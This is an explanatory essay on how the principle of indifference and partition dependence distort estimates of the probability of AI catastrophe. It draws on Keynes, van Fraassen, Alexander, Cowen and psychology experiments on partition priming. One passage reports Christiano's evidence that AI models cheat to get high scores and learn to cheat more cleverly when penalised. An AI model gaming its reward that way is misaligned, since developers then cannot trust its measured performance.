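# Ignorance priors and partition dependence in estimates of AI catastrophe

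## The principle of indifference and why the list of outcomes matters

People who work on artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will end in disaster for humanity. No AI disaster on that scale has happened, so they can't base the estimate on past cases. Some people therefore start from a figure meant to express that they have no evidence either way. They list the possible outcomes and give each the same probability, a rule philosophers call the principle of indifference. Philosophers have known since the nineteenth century that this rule can give different answers to the same question depending on how the outcomes are listed, and estimates of AI risk that start this way have the same problem.

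### AI catastrophe and P(doom)

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a similarly severe and lasting disempowerment of humanity, caused by AI. Disempowerment covers futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control of what happens to them. The definition is based on a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which uses the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Later surveys have reused the phrase, including the audience poll in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

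P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability of AI catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A 10% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of lost control are different beliefs, so published figures often can't be compared directly. The figures also vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 99.9%, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, down to less than 0.01%, by the AI scientist Yann LeCun. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics and puts his own figure at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

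### Credences, partitions and priors

A credence is a degree of belief from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Reasoning with credences requires a partition, which is a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. "Rain" and "no rain" form a partition of tomorrow's weather, but "rain" and "wind" do not, because both or neither could happen.

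Bayesians, the philosophers and statisticians who study how credences should fit together and change, mostly agree on some basic rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out. No credence should be negative, the credences over a partition should add up to 1, and the credence in any broader claim should be the sum of the credences in the outcomes that make it true. One argument for these rules is that breaking them can lead someone to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. If someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, she should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it is false. If she buys both for $105, exactly one pays out, so she loses $5 whether or not the claim is true.

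A prior is the credence someone holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. The ground rules allow almost any prior, and Bayesians disagree about whether to restrict the choice further. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the rules. Objective Bayesians also want priors to be free of bias, which they usually take to mean spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to. An even spread is the usual example of an ignorance prior, which is meant to express the absence of relevant evidence.

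### Equal shares from symmetry and equal shares from ignorance

The idea of spreading probability evenly over possible outcomes is as old as probability theory. In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases, provided the cases are equally possible. By "equally possible" he meant cases we are "equally undecided about". In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes renamed this rule the principle of indifference because he found its existing name, the principle of non-sufficient reason, clumsy. In his formulation, alternatives are equally probable, relative to what we know, if we know of no reason to favour one over another.

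The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* separates two situations that fit that description, one in which the evidence is evenly balanced between the outcomes and one in which there is no evidence at all. A die that a casino has rolled ten thousand times is a balanced case. Its six faces are alike, its weight is even, and each face has come up about as often as the others. A probability of 1/6 for each face summarises that evidence. In *Indifference*, a chapter of *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen describes early gamblers as hard-nosed about this. They considered a die fair exactly if the results came up equally often, and they were ready to draw daggers over one that failed the test.

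Someone who knows nothing about a subject may say "fifty-fifty" when she hears a claim about it. She might give the same probability for a tested coin, but here she has no test results for the number to summarise. Van Fraassen distinguishes two grounds for splitting probability equally among outcomes. One is only that the problem leaves out certain information. The other is a substantive hypothesis that no physical cause favours any outcome. That hypothesis can be false, and rolling a die is a way to test it.

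Knowledge of the set-up also settles which list to use. Laplace calculated the chance of at least one head in two throws of a symmetrical coin. He counted four equally possible cases (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads, tails-tails), three of which contain a head, so the answer is 3/4. Someone who stops counting once a head has appeared would list only three cases (heads at once, tails then heads, tails twice) and, treating them as equally possible, get 2/3. We can tell that Laplace's list is the right one because the first throw lands heads half the time, and the shorter list gives that outcome a probability of only 1/3. Laplace called the judgement that cases are equally possible "one of the most delicate points" of the theory.

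Keynes raised the same problem. To apply the principle to an urn of black and white balls, a person must already have judged that colour makes no difference to which ball comes out. That judgement is usually safe, but it is badly wrong if the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin, and the person drawing uses a magnet. "No reason to favour either" is therefore itself a judgement about the world, and there is much less to base it on for a technology that nobody has built yet than for an urn.

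### One event, several probabilities

The principle of indifference leads to a contradiction in a few steps. If someone divides the possible outcomes into "AI catastrophe" and "no AI catastrophe" and has no reason to favour either, the principle gives each a probability of 1/2. The remark that AI either kills us or it doesn't relies on this partition.

The same person, having learned nothing new, now considers a longer partition: an AI catastrophe, a good outcome in which AI greatly improves human life, and little change, which covers everything else. She has no reason to favour any of these either, so she assigns each a probability of 1/3.

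"Catastrophe" means the same thing on both lists, and "no catastrophe" on the short list is "good outcome or little change" on the long one. Yet the probability of catastrophe is 1/2 on one list and 1/3 on the other. She cannot hold both, because if she keeps 1/2 for catastrophe and accepts 1/3 for each of the other two outcomes, her credences add up to 7/6. She would then be willing to pay about $116.67 for three bets, one on each outcome, that each pay $100 if they win. Exactly one of them will win, so she is certain to get back only $100.

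A longer list can also raise the probability of catastrophe. If she splits catastrophe into "extinction" and "lasting disempowerment" and leaves "no catastrophe" whole, two of the three outcomes are catastrophic, and the probability rises to 2/3. In general, a list with *m* catastrophic entries and *n* harmless ones gives catastrophe a probability of *m*/(*m* + *n*), so one can get any fraction between 0 and 1 by choosing the list.

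If we use the two-way list because it matches the question, the probabilities depend on which question we choose to ask. A yes-or-no question about whether AI will bring a good outcome gives that outcome a probability of 1/2, and the same question about little change gives that 1/2 too. Keynes made this point with a book whose colour the reader does not know. If ignorance gives "this book is red" a probability of 1/2, it does the same for "this book is black" and "this book is blue", so three incompatible claims have a combined probability of 3/2. He thought that counting all the alternatives first would not help, because there is no end to the alternatives one could count.

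Another of Keynes's examples is closer to how people argue about AI. In it, someone has no information about the area or population of any country. By the principle of indifference, she judges a man as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France, so he is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But if she applies the principle directly to the British Isles and France, the two are equally likely. Keynes did not think she could give the British Isles a larger share just because they have two parts, since the number of subdivisions whose names she happens to know is no evidence of how many people live there.

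The same goes for lists of futures. Someone who can name six ways for AI to go wrong and only one way for it to go right has described failure in more detail, but that does not make failure six times as likely as success. If she also has an argument that each of the six is likely, those arguments are evidence and should change her credence according to their strength, but the number of ways she listed is not further evidence.

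### The cube factory

When the unknown is a quantity, there are no separate outcomes to count, so the principle becomes a rule for spreading credence evenly over a range. The same difficulty arises in van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that a cube has an edge shorter than 1 cm?

If we spread credence evenly over edge length, which runs from 0 to 2 cm, the probability that a cube's edge is shorter than 1 cm is 1/2. We could instead spread it evenly over the area of a face, which runs from 0 to 4 square centimetres. A cube has an edge shorter than 1 cm exactly when its face is smaller than 1 square centimetre, which covers a quarter of that range, so the probability is 1/4. Volume runs from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, and the same cubes are those below 1 cubic centimetre, so spreading credence evenly over volume gives 1/8.

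All three calculations concern the same cubes. They disagree because equal steps in length are not equal steps in volume. Edges from 0 to 1 cm give volumes from 0 to 1 cubic centimetre, while edges from 1 to 2 cm give volumes from 1 to 8 cubic centimetres. Someone who spreads her credence evenly over length therefore spreads it very unevenly over volume, with half of it on the smallest eighth of the range.

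Many writers have answered that the question is badly posed unless it specifies which quantity is evenly spread. Van Fraassen thinks that anyone who says this has given up the principle, and he seems to be right. The principle was supposed to supply a probability where information was missing, so we don't need it if it works only once we have that information. Some defenders, including the mathematician Henri Poincaré and the physicist E. T. Jaynes, tried to repair the principle by looking for symmetries in a problem that would single out one description of it. Van Fraassen grants that this solves some of the puzzles but argues that it fails on others.

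Spreading probability evenly can also give conflicting answers in an ordinary forecast. Suppose we know only that a research project will take between one and three years. An even spread over the duration gives a probability of 1/2 that it finishes within two years. An even spread over the speed of work, from a third of the project per year to the whole project per year, gives 3/4. Keynes, following the German scholar Johannes von Kries, found the same mismatch in the volume and density of a substance, which are reciprocals, as duration and speed are here.

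### Why the starting number matters when evidence is weak

A disputed prior does little harm if evidence soon outweighs it, as sometimes happens. The standard rule for learning from evidence is conditionalization, in which one sets the probability of every possibility the evidence rules out to zero and scales up the rest in proportion until they add up to 1. In the usual vocabulary, the credence before the evidence is the prior, the credence after it is the posterior, and the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true is the likelihood of that hypothesis (Easwaran 2011, *Bayesianism II*).

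Suppose a test on an AI system would give a worrying result half the time if a catastrophe were coming and one time in twenty if not. A person with a prior of 50% for catastrophe gives "catastrophe and worrying result" a credence of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and "no catastrophe and worrying result" a credence of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Once the worrying result comes in, only these two possibilities remain, so her posterior for catastrophe is 0.25 out of 0.275, or about 91%. For a person with a prior of 1%, the two credences are 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, so his posterior is 0.005 out of 0.0545, or about 9%.

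They have seen the same result and agree completely about what it is worth. Both have updated correctly. One now thinks catastrophe very likely and the other thinks it rather unlikely, and the whole difference comes from where they began. Stronger evidence would close the gap:

| Prior for catastrophe | After evidence 10 times likelier if catastrophe is coming | 1,000 times likelier | 10,000 times likelier |
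|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 33.3% | 83.3% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 91.0% | 99.0% |

To reach any given posterior, a person who starts at 1% needs evidence 99 times as strong as a person who starts at 50%. Moving the prior from 1/2 to 1/3 lowers the posterior by only a few percentage points here. A small change to the list of outcomes may therefore be harmless, but the dependence on the list becomes a serious problem when different plausible lists give priors as far apart as 50% and 1%.

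The choice of list can also determine whether evidence changes a person's estimate. Keynes took from von Kries a case in which two cards, chosen from different packs, lie face down on a table. Someone turns one over, sees that it is black, and wants to know how likely the other is to be black too. One way to list the possibilities is as four arrangements: both black, both red, black then red, and red then black. If these start out equally likely, the black card rules out two of them, the second card is black in one of the remaining two, and the answer is 1/2, the same as before the card was turned. Suppose instead that three mixtures start out equally likely: both black, both red, and one of each. A black card was certain to appear if both were black but had only an even chance of appearing if there was one of each, so "both black" is now twice as likely as the mixed pair, and the answer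 is 2/3.

The principle of indifference permits either list of outcomes. With ordinary packs of cards, most people would say the probability is 1/2, because they know how the packs are made up. Someone who watches AI develop for ten years without a catastrophe must also choose a list, but she has no such knowledge to guide her. Depending on how she divides her initial credence among the outcomes, each year without a catastrophe should either lower her estimate of the risk for the next year or leave it unchanged.

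## "It either kills us or it doesn't": the fifty-fifty claim

In 2008 Walter Wagner, a high-school physics teacher who feared that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN might destroy the world, filed a lawsuit in Honolulu to stop the particle accelerator from starting up. In an interview broadcast on the satirical television programme *The Daily Show* on 30 April 2009, he put the chance of destruction at one in two (Banks, 2009, *The Daily Show does CERN*). When the correspondent John Oliver asked for details, Wagner explained that something that can happen will either happen or not, "so the best guess is 1 in 2", as quoted in *Mathematical Illiteracy* (Schneier, 2009), and Oliver replied that he wasn't sure probability worked that way.

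The segment ends with the two men in a bunker, where Oliver suggests that if they are the last people alive, they should try to breed, since there is a 50% chance it will work. The joke is a fair objection to Wagner's reasoning, which uses no facts about particle accelerators and so would give any event a 50% chance, including impossible ones.

Ted Bunn, a physicist at the University of Richmond, took the remark more seriously. In *The Daily Show on probability theory*, he points out that Wagner had stumbled on a respectable rule, which is to choose the least informative prior when information is lacking. One way to make "least informative" precise is to maximise entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. For two outcomes with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest, at 1, when *p*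 is 1/2. (With three outcomes on the list, it is highest when each gets 1/3, so the rule still needs someone to supply the list.)

Bunn thinks Wagner was wrong because a prior may take account of everything we already know. Cosmic rays constantly hit the atmosphere at energies similar to the collider's, and the Earth is still here. The physicist John Ellis made this point in the same broadcast, and ATLAS e-News' *Comedy news show takes on the LHC* quotes him as putting the risk from microscopic black holes at "zero percent". We have no equivalent natural experiment for machines more intelligent than people, so the fifty-fifty claim about AI needs a different answer.

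### The claim applied to AI

People who discuss AI risk sometimes make a more careful version of Wagner's argument. They say that once AI transforms the world, we can't predict what will happen, so we have no grounds for treating humanity's survival as the default. They conclude that survival and extinction should get equal probabilities unless someone can claim to know how a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) will behave.

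But if we know nothing about what will happen, we could just as well spread our credence over a different list of outcomes. Suppose we treat every number of survivors from zero to 8 billion, roughly the world's population, as equally likely. The probability of extinction is then about one in 8 billion. Or suppose each person has an even chance of surviving, independently of everyone else. About half of humanity then survives, and the probability that nobody does is 1/2 multiplied by itself 8 billion times, which is practically zero. These are bad arguments for feeling safe, but it's hard to see how they differ in structure from the argument for 50%.

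The same professed ignorance can also lead to a probability of doom near 100%. A reply in *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that someone who is maximally uncertain about the future should expect the atoms of the solar system to end up in a random arrangement, and that most possible arrangements are of no value to humans. The commenter rightly called this an oversimplification.

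Some prominent researchers give 50%. Among them, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British government's AI safety institute, comes closest to choosing that figure because nobody knows. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* ("The threat of humanity's complete destruction"), Irving thinks there is about a 50% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone. He had earlier put the risk between 10% and 90% and did not feel able to be more exact, but then decided that the honest thing was to give the middle of the range.

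This reasoning is better than Wagner's because the ends of the range are claims about AI, so someone who puts the risk at 1% disagrees with Irving about the world. Irving also has reasons on both sides. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he says that AI companies' plans for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) might work, but that we lack compelling evidence that they will keep working once systems become superhuman.

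Taking the middle of a range isn't always neutral, because the middle depends on how we measure it. For a range of 1% to 90%, the midpoint of the percentages is 45.5%, but the starting point from which equally strong evidence for or against would take us to either end is about 23%. Both methods give 50% for Irving's range only because his range is symmetrical.

Other well-known fifty-fifty estimates are not based on ignorance. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the odds of AI taking over at about even if developers build it in the quickest and easiest way open to them. He argues for this from evidence, including AI models that cheat to get high scores and sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise them. Geoffrey Hinton's "50-50", in BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*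 (2024), was his estimate of the chance that AI would become more intelligent than people within 20 years.

Hinton puts the chance of extinction itself well below 50%, although he regards all such figures as guesses. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) reports him as saying that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seems "not an unreasonable estimate".

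### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that our ignorance should make us less worried about extinction. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he argues that no one can foresee the long-term effects of a radically new technology. When the printing press and fossil fuels were new, no one had any real idea what they would change. He thinks people who argue themselves into fearing AI are under an illusion of predictability. Destruction is much easier to describe than a complicated future in which things hold together, so the longer they talk, the more pessimistic they become.

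Cowen's alternative is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. Existential risk from AI is then a "distant possibility" like every other future, and he doesn't think that likeness should impress us. He raises the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land safely. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long period without radical technological change is ending anyway, so we may as well get something in return. He also supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

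Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to infer "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Alexander said he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he answered three possible versions.

Cowen might mean that things very rarely kill humanity, so we should assign a very low probability to AI doing so unless we have strong evidence otherwise. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would be radically uncertain about what it would do, but it would be odd to conclude that we had nothing to worry about. There is no track record of starship visits, and Alexander adds that the track records we might use for AI support opposite conclusions.

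Or Cowen might mean that there are a great many possible futures and extinction is only one of them. Alexander applies this reasoning to the starship too. The aliens might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium for their reactor or convert us to their religion. They might be long dead, or on their way to colonise Venus. If we list a hundred endings and the aliens kill everyone in only one of them, the chance that they kill us seems to be 1%, and someone who thought of more endings could get it below 0.5%.

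Alexander objects that this assumes the endings are equally specific and equally likely. "The aliens want to study us" covers a vast number of ways the visit could go, while another of his endings, in which the aliens have a religious duty to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years, covers hardly any.

Cowen's remark about specific scenarios has a related problem. Every specific scenario may well be unlikely, but extinction could come about in many ways, such as through an engineered virus or a war. If there were thirty mutually exclusive routes to extinction, each with a probability of 1%, the probability of extinction would be 30%. Radical agnosticism gives us no way to tell whether the total is 30% or 0.3%.

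The remaining possibility is that Cowen thinks an unproven danger should count as no danger. Alexander compares this to the early days of the coronavirus pandemic, when, as he describes it, doctors reassured people that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between humans. Nobody had studied this yet, so there was also no evidence that the virus couldn't spread that way, and it later turned out to do so.

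Cowen continued to put the burden of proof on people who expect AI to destroy mankind. In the interview he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that they need to make a more convincing case. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten called this kind of move "null hypothesis football". One side assumes the risk is zero until someone proves there is danger, but the other could just as easily assume danger until someone proves that AI is safe.

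Alexander also asked what number "distant possibility" stood for, since it could mean 1% or 33%, which was his own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. He concluded that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, as you would be if asked "are bloxors greeblic?", you should give it 50%, and that you have to make a specific case for any other number because you are no longer relying on uncertainty alone.

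In his essay, Cowen expects great upheaval and doesn't promise that everything will be fine. He argues for going ahead partly because he sees no realistic way to stop. That argument is about what to do, and it could be right or wrong whatever the probability of extinction is. Alexander's criticism is of the step from "nobody can predict this" to "the probability is low", and it seems correct.

### The argument from negation

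The best argument for Alexander's rule starts from the fact that every statement has a negation. Suppose you have no evidence about whether bloxors are greeblic. Then you also have no evidence about whether they are not greeblic, because evidence against one statement would be evidence for the other. So your ignorance justifies the same credence in both statements. Exactly one of them is true, so the credences must add up to 1, and each must be 1/2.

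This is a good argument against treating every unsupported claim as probably false. "Bloxors are greeblic" and "Bloxors are not greeblic" are both unsupported, and they can't both be probably false. The argument also seems to avoid the problem of choosing a list of possibilities, because a statement and its negation always make a list of two.

In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander asks for the probability of heads in several situations. One involves a fair coin, and another involves a coin that you suspect is biased, without knowing to which side. In a third, he has divided the outcomes of some unknown process, perhaps a roulette wheel or a presidential election, into two bins. He has arbitrarily called one bin "heads" and the other "tails", and he won't tell you which is which. The answer is 50% every time, although you know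 far more about the fair coin than about the unknown process. Alexander concludes that 50% describes the balance between outcomes, not how much you know.

He is right about all of these. The unknown process gets 50% because you don't know which side of the question you have been given. Suppose it lands in one bin 90% of the time. Since he chose the labels arbitrarily, "heads" is equally likely to be the name of either bin, so the probability of heads is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The answer would be the same if the 90% were 99%. "Greeblic" works the same way, since for all you know the word means the absence of some property.

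### Three rival statements

The rule has the same problem as Keynes's book of unknown colour when statements are mutually exclusive. It gives "bloxors are greeblic", "bloxors are plimmish" and "bloxors are dorvic" 50% each when you consider them one at a time. If someone then tells you that exactly one of the three is true, you would presumably give each one 1/3. You still have no idea what any of the words mean, and have learned only that each statement has two alternatives.

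A defender of the rule can reply that it was only meant for statements about which we know nothing, including whether they have rivals. That makes the rule consistent, but it would then rarely apply, because we can nearly always name rivals to a statement whose words we understand.

Rob Wiblin, of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, challenges people who say that total nuclear war, being unprecedented, has a 50/50 chance of happening in the next hundred years. He asks them for the probability of a war in that century, of a war in a later century, and of at least one war over the next two hundred years. They have to answer 50% each time, which he calls an internal contradiction. Someone could hold all three answers if she were sure that a war in either century would be accompanied by a war in the other, but that would be a strange thing to be sure of. If the two centuries were independent,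 each with a 50% chance of war, the probability of at least one war would be 75%.

The fifty-fifty claim contradicts itself when applied to extinction, because humanity can die out only once. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone before 2100 and a 50% chance of doing so in the century after that, the two chances add up to 100% by 2200. But applying the same reasoning directly to whether AI will kill everyone before 2200 gives 50%.

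### Whether "AI will kill everyone" is opaque

Unlike a statement about bloxors, "AI will kill everyone" is a claim we understand. It is true only if nobody survives, while its negation covers every future in which somebody does, from a golden age to a terrible war. Swapping the statement and its negation therefore changes something that matters, and the argument for 50% depended on the two being interchangeable. This doesn't show that the statement is improbable. "Everyone alive today will be dead in two hundred years" is almost certainly true, even though it also requires every person to die.

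Alexander doesn't apply the rule to AI either. In the later post, he says that someone with zero knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, but that most people object because they know quite a lot. They know that most technologies don't destroy the world and that the world has lasted for eons. They also have some reason to think AI is more dangerous than, say, a new way of cracking walnuts. In the same post, he estimates a 20% chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100.

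Background knowledge matters even when we have no direct evidence about a claim. Another reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suggested that a fleet of Vogon warships, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, might be on its way to demolish the Earth, and that rapid AI development might be our only hope. He said there was no evidence for or against this. He meant to mock the fear of AI, but the example is at least as much of a problem for anyone who thinks that a lack of evidence on both sides means 50%, because nobody gives a fleet from a comic novel a 50% chance. It is weaker against the fear of AI, since people can examine the arguments that AI could be dangerous.

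One could still start at 50%, as a reply in *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities* suggests. You can give an unknown proposition 50%, but the probability shifts as soon as you look at the details and ask which paths lead to it and which don't. This is fine if you then take into account everything you know, including the ordinary facts that Alexander mentions. But if someone starts at 50%, adds only the arguments specifically about AI, and never counts what she knew before she heard them, she treats herself as totally ignorant about a subject on which she was only uncertain.

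Cowen is right that our ability to tell a vivid story about destruction is poor evidence that it will happen, and Alexander is right that this gives us no reason to expect safety. But ignorance alone doesn't justify a low number or 50%. In *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions about AI vary widely because we are clueless, and that they therefore carry little information about the world. Yet she thinks that forecasters with good track records, who put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 1%, are probably closer to the truth than those who gave much higher figures. If she can judge which number is closer, she isn't completely clueless, and she would need to explain the basis for that judgement.

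## The hottest day of the week: experiments on partition dependence

Keynes's puzzles show what goes wrong if someone gives equal credence to every outcome on whatever list she has in mind. Psychologists have tested whether people do this. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday.

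Fox and Rottenstreich asked how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the week, or that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Apart from ties, these are the same event, so both questions should get the same answer. The first wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is hotter or that it isn't, and an equal split gives 1/2. The second suggests seven, one for each day, and an equal split gives Sunday 1/7. Answers leaned towards 1/2 with the first wording and towards 1/7 with the second. This effect is called partition dependence: the probability people give an event changes when the same possibilities are divided up differently.

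### The original experiments

The participants were American undergraduates and MBA students. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, pieced together the details of the studies before repeating most of them. (The two wordings are so easy to confuse that their paper swaps them in its opening paragraph.)

In one study, 94 students answered the question about Sunday and also estimated the chance that the University of Illinois would win a scoring title in women's lacrosse, and the chance that General Motors would gain more than any other share in the Dow Jones index of thirty large companies. Of the students who read the which-one wording, 49% answered as if every day, team or company were equally likely, giving Sunday 1/7, for example, compared with 19% of those who read the yes-or-no wording. An answer of 1/2 was more common with the yes-or-no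 wording (19% against 8%).

To rule out the possibility that the which-one wording just makes any event sound less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked another 42 people for the chance that the warmest day of the week would be a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so here the longer list raises the equal share from 1/2 to 5/7, or 71%. The which-one wording now produced the higher answers, averaging 72% against 61%, although the medians were close, at 71% and 69%.

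The participants in these studies knew almost nothing that would help them. In another study, 73 people learned that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants. They also read part of a reference for one applicant, K.T., which described her as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median estimate of her chances was 40% with the yes-or-no wording and 23% with the which-one wording, where an equal share would be 10%. So the wording still mattered when people had some relevant information. Fox and Rottenstreich also had students in a class predict where their own scores would fall within the group, but published almost no details of the method.

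Finally, 144 people chose between a sure $10 and a bet that paid $50 if General Motors beat the other 29 shares that day. Some, picked at random, received what they chose. The bet is worth $25 on average if the chance of winning is 1/2, and about $1.67 if it is 1/30. Of the people who read the yes-or-no wording, 23% took the bet, compared with 11% of those who read the which-one wording. This was weak evidence, because the difference was significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone.

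### The replication

Ding and Feldman ran their version in 2024 as a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before anyone collected data. They recruited 603 Americans online and randomly assigned each person to one wording for all the questions, which came in random order. They also updated the questions. They replaced General Motors, which had left the index, with IBM. In the lacrosse question, they replaced Illinois with Michigan and gave the number of teams as seven.

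| Event | Equal share (yes-or-no / which-one) | Median answer (yes-or-no / which-one) | Effect size in the replication | Original effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% / 14% | 23.75% / 15% | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 50% / 14% | 20% / 15% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| IBM gains more than any other share | 50% / 3% | 10% / 5% | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| A weekday is the warmest day | 50% / 71% | 60% / 71% | 0.48 | 0.87 |
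| K.T. gets a job offer | 50% / 10% | 70% / 50% | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers within the groups. Ding and Feldman could estimate only one original effect size for the first three questions together, so the table repeats it for each.

The wording clearly mattered for the weekday and the job offer. It also mattered for Sunday, but the effect was less than half as large as in 2003. For lacrosse, a test comparing the ranks of the answers showed a difference, but a test comparing their averages did not. Neither test showed a difference for IBM. The bet result did not replicate. 21% of people took the bet after the yes-or-no wording and 24% after the which-one wording, a slight difference in the opposite direction from the original effect.

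Both failures concern the stock market, and Ding and Feldman suggest that people may judge financial questions differently. Another possible reason is that nobody in the replication could win the $50, because everyone received the same fixed payment. A review published with Espinosa (2025), *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, also points out that choosing a bet is a different task from stating a probability. People who got the IBM question first gave an average of 22% with the yes-or-no wording and 14% with the which-one wording. One of the two tests gave convincing evidence of that difference. Earlier questions may have obscured the effect for everyone else, but Ding and Feldman think the order probably mattered very little.

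They call the replication "mostly successful" because three of the four studies replicated. That count depends on whether two questions out of three were enough for the first study to count as replicated, which they say they decided after seeing the results. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". Either label is fair. The replication gives good evidence that wording shifts the probabilities people state, though by less than the original studies suggested, and no evidence that it shifts what they choose.

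Ding and Feldman added a second estimate to every question about a probability. After estimating the chance that the event would happen, people estimated the chance that it would not. The two answers generally added up to about 100%. For Sunday, the averages were 32% and 66% with the yes-or-no wording, and 27% and 71% with the which-one wording. The exception was IBM with the which-one wording, where the averages were 18% and 76%, about six points short of 100%. The wording affected the "not happen" answers in the same questions where it affected the "happen" answers.

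So people can pass the obvious test of consistency and still give an answer that depends on the wording. To catch the inconsistency, we would have to ask the same person about the other outcomes too. If someone gives Sunday 23.75%, the median for the yes-or-no wording, and would give every other day the same probability, the seven answers add up to 166%. With 15%, the median for the which-one wording, they add up to 105%, which is close to the correct total of 100%.

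We can call this a bias because we know that a week has seven days and that Sunday is no more likely than any other day to be the hottest. We don't know any list of possible AI futures to be right, so we couldn't tell which of two wordings had misled people.

### "Fifty" as a way of saying "I don't know"

In the replication, 19% of the people who read the yes-or-no wording about Sunday gave an answer within five points of 50%. They may have split their credence evenly between the two outcomes, but some may not have meant a probability at all. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that people sometimes answer "50" because "fifty-fifty" is an everyday way of saying they have no idea.

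Ding and Feldman's data can't separate the two meanings, but some people may have said "fifty" because they didn't know. With the which-one wording, 11% of people still put Sunday at about 50%, and 8% said about 50% for IBM, although counting seven days or thirty companies would give a much lower number. Asking about the opposite event doesn't identify people who say "fifty" when they don't know, because they can say it both times and their answers will add up to 100%.

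People who answer 50% because they have no idea can distort an average. If 10 people in 100 do this and the other 90 answer 5%, the average is 9.5%, almost twice what everyone with an opinion believes, while the median is still 5%. It therefore matters whether surveys about unlikely events, including surveys about AI, report the average or the median.

### Starting from equal shares and adjusting too little

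Businesses and governments sometimes employ decision analysts to turn experts' opinions into probabilities. The analyst usually lists possible outcomes and asks the expert for the probability of each. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed in five studies that these probabilities lean towards an equal split across whichever outcomes the analyst lists. This happened both with separate events and with quantities that the analyst had divided into ranges.

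Fox and Clemen propose that people begin by giving every listed outcome the same probability, then adjust for what they believe about the outcomes, but not far enough. Earlier researchers had noticed something similar with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. They suggested that naming a cause makes it easier to think of, that people are unsure what each category covers, or that people guess what the researcher wants to hear. Fox and Clemen found that these explanations could not fully account for their own results.

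Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, turned the idea of equal shares into a simple model. A judged probability is a mixture of the equal share and the support for the event, which is the probability that the person's beliefs about it would justify on their own:

judged probability = *w* × (1/*n*) + (1 − *w*) × support

Here *n* is the number of outcomes on the list, and *w*, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight the person gives to the equal split. If *w* is 0, the list makes no difference, and if *w* is 1, the person just counts outcomes.

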